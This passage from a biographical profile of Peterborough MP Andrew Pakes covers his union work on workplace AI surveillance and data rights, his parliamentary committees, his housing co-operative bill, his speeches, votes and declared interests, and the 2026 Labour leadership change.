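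In April 2023 the committee took a position close to Pakes's. It called for compulsory impact assessments, a right for workers to be consulted about surveillance or major changes to their work, and an enforceable code of practice. Several other witnesses had made similar arguments, so he can claim only part of the credit. In August, Prospect (2023) quoted him asking for clearer rules to help workers through the change. In a blog post introduced on Progressive Britain's *Andrew Pakes* page, he complained that workers had been left out of the international AI summit that Rishi Sunak's government held that autumn.

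### The right to disconnect

Prospect also wanted a legal right for workers to ignore work messages outside their hours. Pakes told MPs in 2023 that technology let people take their work anywhere but also meant "our work can follow us everywhere".

The union cites France, Portugal and Australia as models on its policy page. French law makes larger employers negotiate with unions over the right to disconnect. Portugal tells employers not to contact staff during rest periods except in emergencies. Australia lets employees refuse contact unless the refusal is unreasonable. The French approach gives unions the largest role and suits Pakes's general argument best, but it makes the strength of the right depend on what each workplace agrees.

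Labour promised a "right to switch off" before the 2024 election, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 did not create one. Prospect still lists the right among its demands. It has made the least progress of the union's main proposals on technology.

### What became of the data and monitoring proposals

The bill that Pakes criticised never became law. Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* shows that it reached committee stage in the House of Lords in March 2024 and went no further before the election. Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act, became law in June 2025. It left impact assessments largely unchanged, which met Pakes's most urgent demand of 2023.

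But the same act loosened the rules on automated decisions. Employers may now leave more decisions entirely to software, including rejecting a job applicant, provided they tell the person and let them challenge the outcome and have a human review it. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or union membership, face tighter limits. These safeguards protect individuals after a decision has been made, but do not give unions a say before an employer buys the system. Parliament has also not given workers ownership of the data that employers hold on them.

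Progress on monitoring has come mainly through guidance. In 2023 the Commons culture committee asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to turn its draft guidance on monitoring into a code for the designers and operators of workplace technology. In Prospect's *It's vital workers are informed about and involved in designing workplace monitoring*, Pakes welcomed the committee's recommendations and said regulation was "lagging well behind". The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* now offers advice on monitoring, but mainly to employers, who can still choose a product without their workers' agreement.

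The proposal closest to Pakes's own came two years after he left the union. On 8 July 2026 the Labour government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring, covering digital tools that collect or analyse data about workers or make decisions with it. Margolis and Drury (2026), in *UK government consults workplace monitoring technologies*, list three options:

- a statutory code of practice, with guidance
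- a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing the technology
- guidance alone, with no statutory force

The second option would give unions much more than an impact assessment does, because the employer would have to negotiate. BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) notes that employers who ignored this duty would face protective awards, which are payments to the affected workers. The third option would change little. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the government named no preferred approach and was still asking whether it needed to intervene.

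Kate Dearden, the minister for employment rights, was head of research at another union, Community, when she gave evidence to the same 2022–23 business committee inquiry as Pakes. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she said the consultation would build an evidence base on how employers used these tools and how far they told workers about them. So ministers also lacked the reliable figures missing from Pakes's case.

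Outsiders pressed for a firmer commitment. The think tank IPPR called for a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, argued that existing rules left gaps and proposed banning some kinds of monitoring, a stricter measure than any Pakes asked MPs for. Employers organised as well, and the CBI's *Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business* (2026) invited member companies to shape its response. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and by early December there was no sign of a decision.

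## In Parliament since July 2024

Pakes left Prospect for a seat he had won by 118 votes. He asked his first written questions on 17 July 2024 and made his maiden speech, his first in the chamber, on 30 July, according to UK Parliament's *Andrew Pakes Elections won*. Two years later, Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Pakes* counted 344 contributions in Hansard, the official report of debates. A contribution can be a single sentence, such as his "I would adore it" in February 2026, so the total is less impressive than it sounds.

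### Committees and the Defra post

Backbench MPs do much of their detailed work in committees. A bill committee is temporary and goes through one proposed law line by line after the Commons has approved it in principle. The governing party normally has a majority on it. A select committee is permanent and usually follows one department. It cannot change the law, but it can embarrass a minister. Its members come from several parties, question ministers and outside witnesses, and publish reports that the government normally answers.

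Parallel Parliament, a website that compiles parliamentary records, gives the dates of three of Pakes's committee posts. The table adds his other two offices.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Great British Energy Bill committee | 11 September to 15 October 2024 |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee | 28 October 2024 to 27 October 2025 |
| Water (Special Measures) Bill committee | 18 December 2024 to 16 January 2025 |
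| Statutory Instruments Committee | since March 2025 |
| Parliamentary private secretary (PPS), Defra | on the official list of November 2025 |

The first bill set up a publicly owned energy company, and the water bill gave regulators more power over water companies and their bosses' pay. Both suited Pakes's background, as he had a degree in environmental management and had worked for a union with members in the energy industry.

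The environment committee examines Defra, the department Pakes followed from opposition when he worked for Mary Creagh. In March 2025 he asked about the spread of invasive Chinese mitten crabs to Cambridgeshire. Creagh, by then a Defra minister, answered that the department knew of no cost-effective or proven way to control them where they had already settled.

The Statutory Instruments Committee checks the detailed rules that ministers make under powers earlier acts gave them. It considers whether ministers drafted the rules properly and stayed within those powers, but does not judge whether the policy is good.

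A PPS is an MP who works as an unpaid aide to ministers. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation* describes the job as ranging from passing papers between civil servants and ministers to sounding out colleagues and defending policy to them. MPs have long seen it as the first step towards becoming a minister. PPSs belong to the "payroll vote", the MPs whose support a government expects because of the posts they hold. A PPS who wants to vote against the government normally has to resign first.

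The Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary Private Secretaries* (2025) lists 55 PPSs across the government, including Pakes and Tom Rutland at Defra. Pakes had left the environment committee at the end of October, probably because of this appointment, since an MP cannot easily help Defra's ministers while also scrutinising them.

### The co-operative housing bill

Pakes has introduced one bill of his own, on housing co-operatives, a subject he knew from serving on the board of CDS Co-operatives. A housing co-operative owns homes and its members control it, so members who live in those homes help run their own landlord. English law has no separate category for this arrangement, and the courts have to treat these members either as tenants or as people with a licence, meaning permission to live there.

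Most housing association tenants have assured tenancies, which limit a landlord's power to evict them. Parliament excluded "fully mutual" co-operatives, in which every tenant is a member and every member is a tenant or about to become one. Their members' rights therefore depend largely on the agreement they signed and how a court interprets it.

*Berrisford v Mexfield Housing Co-operative* (2011) shows how awkward this can be. The agreement ran from month to month, but the co-operative could end it only on certain grounds. The Supreme Court held that an arrangement with no definite end could not take effect as an ordinary tenancy. It protected the member by applying an old rule that turned the agreement into something the parties probably didn't intend, a 90-year tenancy that the landlord could end on the member's death.

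Under Pakes's bill, members would have occupied their homes "by virtue of their membership of the co-operative and not as tenants". The bill was also meant to set out the rights and obligations of each side. Courts would no longer have had to fit co-operatives into rules designed for other landlords.

A member who stops being a tenant could lose whatever protection a tenancy gives. If the right to a home depends on membership alone, a co-operative could take away someone's home by expelling them. The bill's formal title referred to rights but didn't specify them. A good version of this law would need clear grounds for eviction, notice periods and a right to go to court.

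Pakes introduced the bill on 2 April 2025 under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. It had its first reading, a formality, but went no further and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Few such bills become law without the government's help, and MPs mostly use them to draw attention to a subject.

### Apprenticeships, insecure work and child poverty

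In his speeches, Pakes often connects three problems in Peterborough: too few young people gain useful skills, too many adults have insecure jobs, and too many children grow up poor.

Pakes focused first on skills. When the government published its employment White Paper in November 2024, he called it "a momentous White Paper by a momentous Secretary of State". The day before, he had taken the secretary of state, Liz Kendall, to Peterborough college to meet local employers and apprentices, according to Parallel Parliament's *2 Andrew Pakes debates involving the Department for Work and Pensions*.

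In written questions in October 2024, Pakes asked how many physiotherapy apprentices there were at each level of study, and how many NHS trusts used apprenticeship money to train clinical staff. Ministers replied that, on provisional figures, 191 NHS employers had started 18,400 apprentices in 2023/24, but said they had no validated data on clinical apprentices. In an interview in spring 2025, he argued that apprenticeships should match the government's industrial strategy.

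He returned to the subject in 2026, according to Westminster Brief's archive of Hansard. In January he described a new youth hub, which brings together services for young people at Peterborough United's football stadium. In March he brought apprentices from the engineering company Caterpillar to watch a debate on youth unemployment. In June he said too many young people in the city began adult life on benefits without the skills they needed.

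When the Commons discussed student loans the day after the Caterpillar visit, Pakes said that too few young people in a seat like Peterborough reached either university or an apprenticeship. As NUS president, he had spent two years arguing about how students should pay for university. The two positions are compatible, but his emphasis had moved to people a students' union does not represent.

Pakes voted for the Employment Rights Bill at its first main vote in October 2024, which the government won by 386 to 105. The bill required employers to offer guaranteed hours to people on zero-hours contracts who worked regular hours. Its critics preferred a right to request guaranteed hours. When the bill came back to the Commons on 8 December 2025, Pakes said that few constituencies had more zero-hours contracts and other insecure jobs than his. He gave the example of a constituent who asks for a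 full-time contract and is refused because the legal right is too weak.

This is a strong point about bargaining power, because someone who depends on a manager for next week's shifts may not dare to ask for anything. The counterargument is that a duty to offer hours makes flexible hiring more expensive, so some employers may hire fewer people. That matters in a city with high youth unemployment, and Pakes's example doesn't rebut the counterargument.

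In the January debate, Pakes said an opponent was underestimating the effect of insecure work. He gave the example of his own brother, who in one job had to start driving to work each morning before getting a phone call.

Pakes spoke more in the child poverty debate of 3 February 2026 than in any other. MPs were debating a bill to remove the two-child limit, which had stopped most families on universal credit from claiming extra money for a third or later child. After waiting three hours to be called, he spoke ten times and described the issue as a "driving mission" for many of those present.

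In July 2024 Labour suspended seven of its MPs for voting to scrap the two-child benefit limit. Pakes was not one of them, and he supported the change only after the government had adopted it. Rebels could argue that children stayed poor for longer because MPs like him waited, though he could reply that the seven lost their vote and that the government scrapped the limit when ministers found the money.

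Pakes said in December 2025 that 20,000 children in Peterborough lived in poverty, and in April 2026 that the figure was 43% of the city's children. He said that removing the limit would affect nearly 10,000 of them. Their families may receive more money, but the children may still be in poverty. He seemed to accept this, since he asked the chancellor for an assurance about what would come next. He also argued that the problem included "poverty of ambition", and that many of the parents were in low-paid, insecure jobs.

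### Little on AI or monitoring

Pakes has said little in Parliament about the subject that took up much of his time at Prospect. His clearest contribution on it is a question on 13 January 2025 about the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading the use of AI. In Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Debates between Caroline Nokes and Andrew Pakes*, he thanks the technology secretary for "vision and leadership on this critical issue" and calls the plans exciting. The tone is far more positive than "dodgy surveillance", though a brief question to a minister in his own party was unlikely to contain his whole view.

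None of the 18 written questions on his Parallel Parliament page, which date from July 2024 to September 2025, is about AI, workers' data or monitoring. Westminster Brief's list of debates he spoke in between December 2025 and early September 2026 includes none that were mainly about these subjects. When technology came up, he treated it as useful. He asked how it could help document abuses in Iran, and worried that the poor state of Peterborough's hospital would keep patients from benefiting from better NHS computer systems.

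The government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring in July 2026, which gave Pakes an opportunity to return to the subject. In the Commons the following week, he spoke about the NHS and local government instead. He may have pressed ministers in private, which a PPS is well placed to do, but there is no public sign of it.

He kept up other union interests, including energy, where a large share of Prospect's members work. In September 2025 he asked the energy minister, Michael Shanks, to meet him and a group of Prospect representatives about the resilience of the electricity network. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East pushed up prices, he blamed the Conservatives for investing too little in nuclear power and onshore wind.

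### Speaking for Peterborough

Much of Pakes's other work has been on local issues. In May 2025 he urged the home secretary to stop using a Peterborough hotel that housed 146 asylum seekers. That month he also called on the city council to build an Olympic-sized pool on the site of a closed pool, and said it could be done within five years. In March 2026 he opened a debate at Westminster on public baths and lidos.

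Pakes used parliamentary questions to build a case on home heating. In June 2025 a minister told him that the Boiler Upgrade Scheme, which helps households pay for heat pumps and other low-carbon heating, had paid out 51,109 vouchers worth about £343 million. Two weeks later, in a debate on the gas grid, he cited a figure of only 3% of Cambridgeshire's grants, apparently Peterborough's share, and pointed to fuel poverty in his constituency. If that was Peterborough's share, the scheme was giving little help to a city that needed it.

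He has been more partisan on council funding. In December 2025 he said the city council would receive £65 million more by 2028–29, and that the Conservatives had "some brass neck" to blame councils for being poor after 14 years of cuts. When ministers announced a reorganisation of local government in July 2026, he again blamed austerity for the state of the council's finances.

Pakes lost his temper at least once, in March 2026, when Bob Blackman, a Conservative MP, raised the case of a temple in Peterborough. Pakes complained that Blackman had not spoken to him first and had used parliamentary privilege to make untrue statements. Privilege protects MPs from being sued for what they say in the chamber. Commons rules restrict what MPs may say about one another's honesty. Pakes apologised to the House and then said again that Blackman's account was "not factual".

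His first written questions were about Gaza. He asked how the government would pursue a ceasefire and the release of hostages, when it had last met the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and how safe British-funded aid projects were. He may have had a local reason as well as a moral one, since the Workers Party, which had campaigned hard on Gaza, had just done well in Peterborough.

More recently, Pakes has taken up complaints about postal deliveries. In *Special Update on Royal Mail from Andrew Pakes MP* (2026), he told constituents that some residents had gone weeks without deliveries and missed hospital appointments. Royal Mail blamed staffing problems and said it was recruiting. Pakes called the continuing delays "not acceptable". A branch of the postal workers' union put the update on its website on 20 November.

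### Votes

According to Parallel Parliament, Pakes had taken part in 335 divisions (formal Commons votes) by some point before July 2026. It found none in which he had voted against the majority of his party.

In at least one apparent exception, Pakes voted against the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill on 29 November 2024, according to State.com, which lists MPs' votes on major bills. The bill would let some terminally ill adults get help to end their lives, and MPs approved it in principle by 330 to 275. Most of the Labour MPs who voted supported it.

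The likely explanation is that this was a free vote. Party managers known as whips tell MPs how to vote on most questions, but usually let them decide on matters of conscience. Free votes have no party line to break, so a tracker of party loyalty has good reason to exclude them. Parallel Parliament does not say beside its figure whether it counts them, so this is an inference, and if it does count them, the figure is wrong.

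There is no sign that Pakes has defied the whips, but he may not have agreed with every measure. An MP who dislikes a bill can stay away, and a count of votes cast will miss this. Pakes has also had reasons to be loyal, first as a new MP and then as a parliamentary private secretary. The vote on assisted dying is useful because it is one of the few in which he had a free choice, although his reasons can't be inferred from it.

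### Declared interests

MPs must register donations, gifts and outside earnings above set amounts, and mention any relevant interest when they speak. State.com lists Pakes's two main donors as the Business Council of Co-operatives and Mutuals in Australia, which gave £13,194, and the GMB union, which gave £2,000.

The Australian money probably paid for a visit. British law generally bars MPs from accepting political donations from foreign organisations but lets them accept reasonable travel costs for trips abroad. The sum is ordinary for a long-distance trip, and a visit would fit his long involvement with co-operatives.

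At the start of his speech in the gas grid debate, Pakes declared his membership of the GMB, which represents workers in the gas industry. He also declared the support the union had given him and his former post as a deputy general secretary.

### The 2026 leadership crisis and the post at Defra

In May 2026 several PPSs, including Melanie Ward and Sally Jameson, resigned in opposition to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Peterborough Today reported that Pakes publicly backed Starmer that month, when Labour also did poorly in the city council elections.

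If Pakes was still a PPS, he could hardly have called for Starmer to go and kept the post, so his support is weak evidence of what he thought privately. But he could have resigned, as Ward and Jameson had when they faced the same choice.

Starmer still lost the leadership, and Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (LSE, 2026). Burnham appointed 61 PPSs, which the Institute for Government called the largest group ever. Gilmour (2026) reported that the new chief whip, Anneliese Midgley, promised them more chances to speak in Parliament and the media, as long as they kept to government policy.

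Some of Starmer's PPSs kept roles under Burnham. Alistair Strathern stayed at the Treasury and Anna Gelderd moved from the energy department to the Foreign Office, according to LabourList's *Who's who in Andy Burnham's government* (2026). Ward and Jameson, who had resigned, became ministers. Others lost their posts, and The Spectator Australia's *Burnham welcomes the hard-left into government* (2026) quoted the former minister Tulip Siddiq complaining about the sackings.

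Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Private Secretaries* (2025) records that Pakes was a PPS at Defra in November 2025, when the government said it would update its list "periodically". That is the last confirmed date for his post, and whether he is still a PPS is not confirmed.

There are two hints that he has left. First, most of the ministerial jobs at Defra changed, and PPSs often lose their posts when the ministers they serve move. Farmers Weekly's *Jenny Riddell-Carpenter joins Defra in Burnham reshuffle* reported that Creagh had left, that Stephen Morgan and Emma Hardy had stayed but changed rank, and that only Baroness Hayman kept the same job. Second, on 3 September 2026 Pakes questioned a minister in the Commons about bluetongue, a livestock disease and so a Defra matter. By convention, a PPS does not question the department they work for.

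Neither hint is strong. In January, two months after he appeared on the Defra list, Pakes had also spoken about inheritance tax on farms, although that was mainly a Treasury matter. Midgley's changes may also have relaxed the convention. There is better evidence that he sits on the Statutory Instruments Committee, as Beyond the Vote lists him as a member.
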